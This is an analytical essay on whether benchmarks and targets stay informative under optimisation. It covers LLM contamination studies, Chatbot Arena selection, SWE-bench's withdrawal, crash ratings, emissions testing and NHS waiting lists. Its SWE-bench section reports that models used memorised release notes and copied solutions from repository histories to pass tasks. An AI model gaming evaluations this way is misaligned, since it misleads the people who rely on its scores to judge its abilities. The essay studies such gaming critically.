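Contamination changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. Xiao and Cheng tested this with 47 public models and four benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026). They compared each model's results on the original questions with its results on paraphrases and on newly generated, unpublished questions. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same.

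| Benchmark | Content | Original against paraphrased | Original against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.989 | 0.966 |
| ARC | School science | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 0.976 | 0.862 |
| All four | | 0.997 | 0.972 |

No model moved more than three places in the combined ranking when paraphrases replaced the original questions. To test whether their method could detect training on test questions, Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained that way. Paraphrasing the GSM8K questions lowered two of these models by 10 and 17 places. A model trained only on the legitimate practice problems did not fall.

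Among the public models, Xiao and Cheng found only three cases out of 188 in which comparisons with both the paraphrases and the new questions showed an unusual advantage on the original test. In the largest, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K had an advantage over the typical model of 16 points on one comparison and 6 on the other.

This is good evidence that the ranking held up, with two qualifications. The 47 models range from small to very large, so most pairs are easy to tell apart, and several close competitors could have swapped places even with a correlation near 1. The models also date from about 2024. Newer models receive much more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful answers, and Xiao and Cheng warn that this can make memorisation undetectable by tests like theirs.

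Their data support the first half of their title less well. They measured each public model's advantage relative to the others, so they could not detect inflation that all the models shared. Their claim that contamination raises scores in general comes from earlier research.

In a severe case, unequal contamination can put a weak model ahead of a much stronger one. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100 per cent on them, while GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, scored 84.5 per cent. On 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o mini led by 81 per cent to 74. The 7-point lead is uncertain with so few questions, but the small model's advantage had clearly gone. The training had also raised the small model's score on the fresh questions from 53 per cent to 74, so practice on one set of questions had made it much better at others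 of the same type.

In coding, researchers have looked more at memorisation than at rankings. *SPENCE* (2026) tested models on turning plain-English questions into database queries, using paraphrases increasingly different from the original wording. On three older benchmarks, accuracy fell steadily as the wording diverged. On the newer BIRD benchmark, the trend was weak and mostly indistinguishable from zero. This pattern is consistent with models having memorised parts of the older tests, but it does not show whether the best model on an old coding benchmark is still the best on new tasks.

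### Benchmarks that developers publicise

Developers have the most reason to raise their scores on the benchmarks they advertise. If they do so without improving the model in general, the model should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for this difference.

They first placed models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

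score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

For the gaming test, they counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the analysis with different choices of that benchmark.

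The average model looked 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks than on the others. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so this difference is equivalent to two to three months of progress. It is not statistically significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37.

With only 19 benchmarks, however, the test could have missed a sizeable effect. An average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, if chance differences are about normally distributed. An effect would then have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, equivalent to six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The ten models that Ho and colleagues rated highest were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so inflation too small for this test to detect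 could still reorder all of them.

The method also cannot detect a boost that all models share. In the formula, raising every model's capability on a benchmark by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the benchmark's difficulty, so the benchmark would appear easier. Ho and colleagues also tried to exclude models that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, which removed some of the most likely cases of gaming. Their result is evidence against very large and uneven gaming by major developers, but it is compatible with a good deal of milder gaming.

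### Giving every model the same practice

Even without contamination, some models can be trained much more than others on the kind of task a test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Adding many multiple-choice questions to the training data isn't cheating, but the model will do better on multiple-choice tests than an equally able model trained without them.

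Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently if the models have had unequal practice. Suppose that with full practice model A would score 80 per cent on each of two mathematics tests and model B would score 75 per cent, and that either model would score 10 points lower on a test it had not practised for. A's developer has prepared it only for the first test, and B's developer only for the second. A then leads by 80 to 65 on the first test, while B leads by 75 to 70 on the second. If both models practise for both tests, A leads by 5 points on each.

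Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained all the models on the same practice data before testing them. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Under ordinary testing, τ averaged 0.52 (Zhang, 2026, personal website), which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of pairs on average. After equal practice, the average rose to 0.76, or 88 per cent of pairs, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper.

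Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt report that agreement between benchmarks became nearly perfect among models from the same family, and that a single number per model accounted for almost all of the differences in scores. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to have come more from differences in how the models were prepared than from differences in their abilities.

Benchmarks that agree with one another could still share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a test against real use. The method also measures what a model could do after practice, whereas most customers use it as released. The practice a developer has already given a model is a real advantage to a company that needs it to answer multiple-choice questions right away. Outsiders can seldom apply the method to commercial models, because they cannot retrain them freely.

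Differences in preparation don't explain all disagreement between benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test models on scoring software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. The same ten models ranked quite differently on the two benchmarks, with τ of 0.29 and 0.24 on the two tasks. These values are imprecise because there were only ten models. The benchmarks also had incompatible rules for extracting and marking answers, which equal practice might not fix.

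#### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no practice data, and the choice of substitute matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer:

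1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on that question, so that it learns the format.
2. Have the model answer each of the benchmark's other questions many times.
3. Treat its most common answer to each question as correct, and reward the model for giving it.

Under ordinary testing, models ranked very differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. After this procedure, the two rankings were much more alike. Two other benchmarks, whose rankings already agreed, still agreed afterwards.

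The model is trained on the test questions, though without their answers, and this could cause overfitting. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

They then used the method to examine models that other researchers had trained for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, these models beat their base model by an average of 27 points. After all of them had received the same practice, the gap almost disappeared, but models trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept their lead.

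Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The scores behind the 27-point gap came partly from different papers, so differences in testing may explain some of it. The base model also received reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that had improved the models it was compared with. The experiment therefore shows that the gains were easy to reproduce, but they would still benefit a user who needs a model to solve such problems.

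### Choosing which model to submit

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Developers cannot memorise the prompts in advance, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found another way they could raise their ratings.

The Arena allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period Singh and colleagues studied. In their simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them. Singh and colleagues also entered several versions of their own on the real site, and found that a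 developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

If a company picks the highest-rated of ten identical versions, the winner was merely lucky, and new votes would bring its rating back down. If voters really prefer one version, its rating correctly reflects their preference, although rivals who could submit only one version had less chance of finding such a winner. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce an average gain of 100. After thousands of votes, the variation due to luck should be much smaller than that, so most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences in appeal.

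Companies with popular commercial models also received more of the Arena's data, because the site showed their models more often and removed fewer of them. Singh and colleagues conclude that this led developers to overfit to the Arena. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer rather than how well a model performs on long, consequential tasks. A rating can therefore still measure votes well while becoming a worse guide to usefulness.

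Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because they may not reflect what users like. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared models' combined ranking on five benchmarks with their rankings by helpfulness and honesty. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the rank correlations were only 0.04 to 0.20. Giving more weight to the questions that best predicted preferences raised them to between 0.33 and 0.71. The helpfulness and honesty judgements came from software trained to imitate preferences, so real users might agree with the benchmarks more or less than this. Fresh questions of the same kind would not have revealed the mismatch.

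### Why OpenAI withdrew two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects. A model must write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after engineers removed unsuitable tasks from an earlier one, and developers widely used it to compare models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Faulty tasks, contamination and saturation all contributed to the decision.

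Faulty tasks limit the score a model can reach honestly. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing a correct fix, and one required a function name that the task never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the task had not requested. If all of these roughly 82 tasks were impossible and the rest of the benchmark was sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent.

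Contamination can push a score past that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it used details from the software's later release notes in its written reasoning to work out a requirement that the task had left out. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce specific details of some original fixes or task descriptions. This shows that they had seen some of the material, but not how many points each gained from it.

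The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so the benchmark was also close to saturation. The six-point rise is 30 tasks, fewer than the near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. Memorisation could therefore account for a rise of that size, and small differences between the leading models no longer meant much. Comparing a model that scores 80 per cent with one that scores 30 is much more reliable, because neither problem could easily produce a 50-point gap.

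Saturation can also end a benchmark's usefulness without any gaming. By June 2024, the top models were scoring above 95 per cent on GSM8K, and the results on GSM1k suggest that the leading ones really could do the arithmetic. The test could no longer separate them because they answered nearly every question correctly.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Automated checks with a final human judgement had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers had found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, based on an independent audit of the whole set, judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

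Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass because their tests did not check the whole fix. This helps explain how a model could score 80 per cent on a benchmark in which 30 per cent of the tasks were faulty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

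Faulty tasks cannot explain the whole rise. Even if the engineers were right about all 249 tasks, and the best model went from failing all of them to passing all of them, those tasks would account for 34 of the 57 points gained. The other 23 would have come from sound tasks. Copying is harder to rule out, because a model can copy the answer to a sound task as easily as to a faulty one. Measuring how much of the remaining rise was real would require new tasks whose solutions the models could not look up.

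## Car crash ratings and deaths on the road

Most of the checks on machine learning benchmarks compared one test with another, but researchers can check car safety ratings more directly because governments count the deaths that the ratings are meant to help prevent. Since 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit organisation funded by American car insurers, has crash-tested new cars and rated them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. For three decades manufacturers have designed cars to earn good ratings, and researchers have compared those ratings with deaths on American roads.

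### How a car earns its rating

The first IIHS test, called moderate overlap, imitates a head-on crash that is slightly off-centre. A car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier that overlaps 40 per cent of the car's width, on the driver's side. In the side test, which IIHS introduced in 2003, a 1,500-kilogram barrier shaped like the front of a sport utility vehicle (SUV) hits a stationary car at 31 mph.

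Two dummies, each the size of a small woman, sit in the driver's seat and the seat behind it. Instruments in the dummies measure the risk of injury to the head and neck, the torso, and the pelvis and legs. Engineers also check whether the dummies' heads hit anything hard and how far the crash pushes in the B-pillar (the post between the front and rear doors).

The original side test combined nine such results into one rating. A good result added no penalty points, an acceptable one added 2, and a marginal or poor one added between 4 and 20. A car with up to 6 points was rated good, and one with 34 or more was rated poor. A car with a marginal structure, worth 6 points, could therefore still be rated good overall if all its other results were good.

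Good results help to sell cars. IIHS gives Top Safety Pick awards to cars that do well across its tests, and it often changes the requirements from year to year. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race*, used these changes to separate the award's effect on sales from the effect of being a better car. Among cars with the same test results, an award raised sales in Texas by about 11 per cent. Manufacturers have responded quickly to new tests. The share of tested cars that earned a good side rating rose from 17 per cent in 2003 to 100 per cent in 2010.

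### Comparing ratings with deaths

The earliest check of these ratings against road deaths was Farmer (2005), *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*. Cars rated good in the moderate overlap test generally had fewer driver deaths per registered vehicle than cars rated poor, but cars with the two middle ratings did not always fall in between.

Farmer then looked at fatal crashes between two similar cars, one rated good and the other poor. This is a fairer comparison, because both drivers were in the same collision. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) reports that the odds of dying were 34 per cent lower for the driver of the good car, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 65 per cent lower to 22 per cent higher. In head-on crashes, which the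 test imitates, the odds were 74 per cent lower, with an interval from 28 to 91 per cent lower. The good cars were clearly safer in those crashes, but the size of the benefit was uncertain. In a summary of its ratings, IIHS (2025) gives a smaller reduction of 46 per cent for head-on crashes between similar cars.

The evidence for the side test is stronger. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) divides the number of drivers who died in left-side crashes between 2000 and 2009 by the estimated number of drivers involved in such crashes. It includes only cars with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so the presence of airbags could not explain the differences in death rates. It also recalculates each rating without the rear dummy's results, which have little bearing on whether a driver survives.

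| Driver-only rating | Drivers killed | Deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes | Reduction in risk compared with poor, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 92 | 70% |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 64% |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 49% |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | – |

The last column adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. All three reductions are statistically significant, and the risk of death falls with each better rating. Neighbouring ratings are harder to tell apart. Drivers of good cars had a 16 per cent lower adjusted risk than drivers of acceptable cars, but with only 44 deaths in the acceptable group, chance could easily produce that gap. With the published ratings, which include the rear dummy, drivers of marginal cars died slightly less often per crash than drivers of acceptable ones.

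IIHS added the small overlap test in 2012. It imitates a crash in which the front corner of a car hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole. Only 25 per cent of the car's width hits the barrier, so the impact often misses the main structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver deaths with police-reported frontal crashes, with adjustments similar to the side study's. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars, and drivers of acceptable-rated cars were 11 per cent less likely. The 5 per cent reduction for marginal-rated cars was not statistically significant.

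The figures of 74, 70 and 12 per cent describe different crashes, so they do not show a decline in how well the ratings work. The first two concern crashes much like the ones in the test. The third covers every kind of frontal crash, because federal databases do not identify small overlap crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate overlap ratings. If they also caused a quarter of the deaths in Teoh and Monfort's data, and the rating made no difference in other frontal crashes, a 12 per cent reduction overall would mean about a 48 per cent reduction in small overlap crashes. The baseline had also improved. By 2012 nearly all new cars were rated good on the moderate overlap test, so even a car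 with a poor small overlap rating was usually well built for other frontal crashes.

### Who did the research, and who drives the cars

IIHS staff carried out all of these validation studies, and they have an interest in showing that the programme works. The death counts come from a government census of fatal crashes, which other researchers can check, and IIHS has published weak results as well as strong ones. But its staff chose which cars to include and what to adjust for.

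There is less evidence from outside IIHS, and it is less consistent. Duong and Scott found that award-winning cars had a lower risk of death in two-car crashes in Texas. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity* (Fu and Lee, 2022) describes an earlier study by Philips and colleagues that linked better IIHS and government ratings to less severe injuries, but the effects were much smaller than the researchers had expected.

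*Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between side ratings and deaths in the back seat. In crashes on the passenger's own side, 58 per cent of those in good-rated cars died, compared with 55 per cent in poor-rated ones. However, only 172 of these passengers were in rated cars. The study covered only fatal crashes, so it left out those in which a good-rated car had kept everyone alive.

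Another worry is that people who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully. Teenagers made up 10 per cent of the drivers of poor-rated cars in left-side crashes, but only 5 per cent of the drivers of good-rated ones. Schumacher and colleagues found that people in lower-rated cars were less likely to wear seat belts, and Teoh and Lund did not adjust for seat belt use. Adjusting for driver and vehicle characteristics lowered Teoh and Lund's estimated benefit of a good side rating only from 76 to 70 per cent, but the driver characteristics they used, age and sex, are rough guides to how someone drives.

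Deaths in other kinds of crash suggest a way to test this. Per registered vehicle, good-rated cars had a 68 per cent lower death rate than poor-rated cars in crashes on the occupant's side, and a 57 per cent lower rate in frontal crashes, which the side test does not simulate. If careful drivers and other safety features caused the whole frontal difference, and reduced deaths in side crashes by the same proportion, better side protection would account for a further reduction of only about 26 per cent.

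That is probably too low, because a stronger passenger compartment should help in frontal crashes too. Teoh and Lund found that the structure rating predicted deaths better than any other part of the side rating, and it was the only part that remained statistically significant when they considered all the parts together. Buyers can hardly see how far a pillar will bend, so physical protection is a likelier explanation than careful drivers choosing stronger pillars. The main estimate also counted deaths per crash, which accounts for differences in how often people crash but not in how severe their crashes are.

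Drivers could also hide some of the benefit by taking more risks in cars they believe are safe. Duong and Scott tried to remove this effect by using the individual test results, which they assume buyers notice less than the award. The estimated benefit of an award-winning car then grew, as expected if its owners tended to have more dangerous crashes. But the new estimate was a reduction of 0.18 percentage points in the risk of death, which is more than the average risk in their data (0.11 per cent). The estimate is therefore only weak evidence for the direction of the effect, and it can't be used to judge the size.

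The benefit of a good side rating could be well below 70 per cent, but only a very large difference between drivers could explain all of a threefold gap in deaths per crash. The order of the ratings has remained informative, at least between the top and the bottom of the scale.

### When nearly every car is good

The measurements behind a crash rating can remain useful even after the rating is saturated. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* (Teoh and Arbelaez, 2022) compared the raw side-test measurements with driver deaths from 2000 to 2016. On most measures, at least 75 per cent of the cars were within the good range, yet every measure examined was still associated with the risk of death.

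For example, 10 centimetres less B-pillar intrusion was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk. Fewer than half of the cars were in the good range for intrusion, but most were in the good range on the other measures. On those measures, part of the association may come from the minority of cars outside the good range. The study is therefore better evidence that the ratings discarded useful information than that every difference between good cars matters.

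Teoh and Arbelaez suggested that IIHS require better results on the same measurements for a good rating. In practice, IIHS has mostly added or replaced tests after studying the crashes that still killed people in cars with good ratings. When it introduced the small overlap test, about 10 per cent of the cars it tested were rated good and 40 per cent were rated poor. By 2023, almost all were rated good.

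In 2021 IIHS introduced a tougher side test that raised the crash energy by 82 per cent, using a 4,200-pound barrier at 37 mph instead of a 3,300-pound one at 31 mph. According to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021), the first 20 small SUVs to take the new test had all been rated good on the old one. This time one was rated good, nine acceptable, eight marginal and two poor. In 2022 IIHS added a back-seat dummy to the moderate overlap test, and it retired the roof-strength test because nearly every car was passing it.

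The government's five-star ratings show how scores can cluster near the top. In Fu and Lee's study of two-car crashes in Maryland between 2015 and 2020, more than 90 per cent of the cars had four or five stars. For women, being in a car with a higher overall or frontal-crash rating reduced the probability of serious injury by only about 5 per cent on average, and the effect varied widely between individuals. Fu and Lee concluded that these ratings did not give women reasonable information about safety.

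A harder test makes cars' ratings differ again, but the evidence that validated the old test is less relevant to the new one. The 70 per cent figure applies to the original side test. Schumacher and colleagues note that there are not yet enough years of data to estimate how many lives the updated tests have saved.

### The estimate of lives saved

A rating can predict deaths without having prevented any, since manufacturers might have improved their cars anyway. Schumacher and colleagues estimated the programme's benefit by asking how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars on the road had never risen. For each test and year, they calculated

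lives saved = D · E · (G − G₀) / (1 − E · G).

D is the number of deaths in rated cars in the relevant type of crash, G is the share of those cars with a good rating that year, and G₀ is the share at the start. E is how much lower the death rate is in good-rated cars than in all other rated cars, as a proportion. Suppose 1,000 people die in a year, the death rate in good-rated cars is half that in the others, and the share of good-rated cars has risen from 20 to 80 per cent. The formula gives 500 lives saved, so 1,500 people would have died if the share had stayed at 20 per cent.

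Their total for 1999 to 2024 is 48,352 lives saved. The moderate overlap test accounts for 24,920 of these, the side test for 18,224, the two small overlap tests for about 3,800 and the roof test for 1,432. To avoid crediting the ratings with lives saved by other improvements, they restricted the calculation to cars with frontal airbags and, from the 2008 model year, side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. They also calculated the benefit separately for people with and without seat belts, which lowered the total from 52,937, partly because it excluded deaths in which belt use was unknown.

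They did not adjust for drivers' ages or vehicles' weights. More than a third of the total comes from people not wearing seat belts in frontal crashes covered by the moderate overlap test. For them, a good rating was associated with a 44 per cent lower death rate, compared with 19 per cent lower for people wearing belts. Farmer's more careful comparison of drivers in the same crashes could not rule out zero benefit across all crash types.

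The larger problem is the assumption that cars would have stopped improving on these tests without IIHS. Schumacher and colleagues argue that the government's tests had already had most of their effect before the equivalent IIHS tests began, but manufacturers might still have strengthened their cars for other reasons, though more slowly. Some choices lower the estimate, such as leaving out improvements to unrated cars and the lives saved by side airbags that the ratings had encouraged manufacturers to install. The total is more convincing as an estimate of how much safer cars have become in these crashes than as a count of deaths that IIHS prevented.

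### Stronger on the driver's side

The small overlap test originally struck only the driver's side. In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings on this test and crashed them in the same way on the passenger's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), one would have been rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. In the passenger-side crash, the RAV4's structure intruded up to 13 inches further than in the driver-side crash, and the door came open.

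The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visible reinforcement on the driver's side only. Two other models looked symmetrical, but their structure also intruded much further into the cabin on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side. The remaining models' structures performed about equally well on both sides.

A further check suggests that incentives were responsible. IIHS ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left already ran moderate overlap tests on that side of the car, but only IIHS ran a small overlap test. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if this let them improve more cars quickly.

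Ford made a similar choice with its 2015 F-150 pickup. IIHS normally tests the best-selling version of a model, in this case the one with four full doors. Ford had added parts to that version's front frame but not to the extended cab's, which has smaller rear doors. When people asked whether the extended cab was as safe, IIHS (2015) tested it too and rated it marginal on the small overlap test, compared with good for the four-door version.

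In both cases the manufacturers had improved protection for the driver in the tested version, but it would be a mistake to assume that the rating applied to the front passenger seat or to another version of the truck. The GPU kernels that ran faster only at the measured settings had a similar limitation, but a crash laboratory can test the other side of a car fairly easily. IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017, and by 2023 virtually every car it tested was good on both sides.

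### Emissions tests that cars could recognise

European and American regulators also test cars in laboratories for pollution and fuel use. Manufacturers must meet legal limits on these tests, so they have at least as much reason to do well on them as on crash tests. But a car's computer can recognise one of these tests and change how the engine runs, while it cannot strengthen a steel pillar just before a crash.

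Volkswagen exploited this in nearly 11 million diesel cars. As ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) explains, illegal software detected the test and temporarily reduced emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants. On the road, the same cars emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. (ICCT is the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation.)

The problem went beyond one company's fraud. ICCT compiled road tests of 541 diesel cars approved under the two most recent European standards at the time. On the road, those approved under the newer standard, Euro 6, averaged about 4.5 times its limit for nitrogen oxides, and only 10 per cent met the limit. MIT News reports that diesel cars from ten major manufacturers emitted up to 16 times more on the road than in tests, without breaking any European Union law. A manufacturer could legally tune its engines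 to the narrow conditions of the test.

Official figures for carbon dioxide emissions, which depend directly on fuel use, also fell further below emissions on the road. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compared the official figures with fuel records that drivers had entered on a German website. Cars first registered in 2001 emitted 4 per cent more on the road than in the official test, and those first registered in 2016 emitted about 37 per cent more. ICCT (2016) had earlier estimated the gap at 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2015, which meant that less than half of the official reduction had happened on the road.

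Regulators replaced this test too, introducing a more realistic procedure in 2017. The gap was only 8 per cent for cars registered in 2018, but it then began to grow again. For cars registered between 2021 and 2023, it was 11 to 12 per cent in the drivers' records and 18 to 19 per cent according to meters built into about 8 million cars, so the size of the gap also depends on the data used.

The official figures also became much less informative about changes in emissions over time. The official average for new cars with exhaust emissions fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that these cars' emissions on the road fell by only 1 per cent.

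The official figures could still rank cars correctly despite these gaps, and the IIHS studies mainly tested ranking. However, plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or fuel, do disrupt the ranking. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value on average, mainly because people drove on battery power much less than the test assumed. At the average gap for each type of car, a plug-in hybrid rated at 30 grams per kilometre would emit about 150 on the road, while a petrol car rated at 120 would emit about 143.

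The built-in meters now give regulators an independent check on ordinary driving. The European Union has required them in new cars with combustion engines since 2021, and the European Commission must assess whether it can use the readings to adjust manufacturers' official results from 2030.

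## Hospital waiting-time targets in England and New Zealand

Shorter hospital waits are a goal in themselves as well as a metric, because patients want to be treated sooner. But hospitals record their own waiting times, so staff can shorten a recorded wait without treating anyone sooner. They can also treat some people sooner by neglecting other work. After 2000, the government in England set waiting-time targets that hospital managers could lose their jobs for missing. New Zealand set a similar target in 2009, with milder consequences. Researchers have since compared the recorded waits with other hospital records and with deaths. They found that a target can help patients even while it makes some recorded times misleading.

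### Waiting for an operation in England and Scotland

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is free to patients and rations planned operations largely by making people wait. A patient sees a family doctor, waits to see a hospital specialist, and then waits again for admission. In 1997 some people still waited more than 18 months for admission.

In 2000 the government in England announced that the longest permitted wait for admission would fall in steps from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. It gave each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and six of the nine most important targets concerned waiting times. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, report that 12 trusts received no stars in 2001 and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central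 control.

Scotland's health service followed much the same policies as England's until 1999, when the UK government handed control to a new Scottish administration. Scotland kept a 12-month limit on waits and lowered it to nine months only in 2003–04. It did not publish waiting times for individual hospitals or punish managers for long waits.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the new regime. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one country's change from the other's:

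effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

Suppose the share of people waiting over six months fell from 28 to 24 per cent in England and rose from 20 to 23 per cent in Scotland. The estimated effect would be −4 − 3 = −7 percentage points. England's fall alone would understate the effect, because Scotland's rise suggests that the share in England would otherwise have risen.

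This removes any lasting difference between the countries, but it works only if their waits would have changed by the same amount without the targets. Propper and colleagues tested this by comparing trends before 2000 and found no significant difference.

The share of people on the waiting list who had waited over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. The reduction was larger for longer waits: roughly 20 per cent for waits over six months, 35 per cent for waits over nine months and 60 per cent for waits over a year. Some estimates shrank when Propper and colleagues adjusted for health spending, staffing or the population's health, but all still showed a larger fall in England. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of the threats to managers, because England introduced both together.

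### Who counted as waiting

The two countries counted their waiting lists differently. Scotland's published figures left out people who had put off their admission, had a condition of low clinical priority or needed highly specialised treatment. In December 2002 this removed about 30,000 of the 109,000 people on the list.

In the published figures, Scotland had a smaller share of people waiting over six months than England throughout the period, and almost nobody waiting over a year. When Propper and colleagues added back the patients missing from those figures whose waits hospitals had recorded, Scotland had the larger share from March 2000. In early 2004, more than 10 per cent of people on Scotland's list had waited over nine months, while England's published figure had reached zero.

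England's published figures also left out some waiting time, because hospitals could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable for surgery, and the time they spent suspended did not count. Propper and colleagues therefore also used hospitals' records of each patient they admitted, which neither government used to check its targets. These records covered the whole time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission, including any time suspended. On this measure, long waits in England fell less clearly than on the published lists, and they remained more common than in Scotland.

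Even so, England improved significantly relative to Scotland on all three sets of figures. For waits over six months, the admission records gave a relative improvement of about 6 points, nearly the same as the published lists, and adding Scotland's missing patients raised the estimate to about 9. The published figures were therefore a reasonable guide to which country was improving faster, although they were a poor guide to which had the longer waits.

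### Looking for harm elsewhere

A follow-up study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), used the admission records to estimate how the targets changed waits of different lengths.

| Point in the range of waits | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile (very short waits) | +0.9 days |
| 25th percentile | +1.1 days |
| Median | No significant change |
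| 75th percentile | −11 days |
| 90th percentile (long waits) | −55 days |
| Average | −13 days |

The longest waits fell by far the most, while the shortest grew by about a day. Hospitals could have achieved this by neglecting work that nobody was checking, so Propper and colleagues also looked for signs of that.

| What might have suffered | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Number of planned admissions | 11% more |
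| Number of emergency admissions | No significant change |
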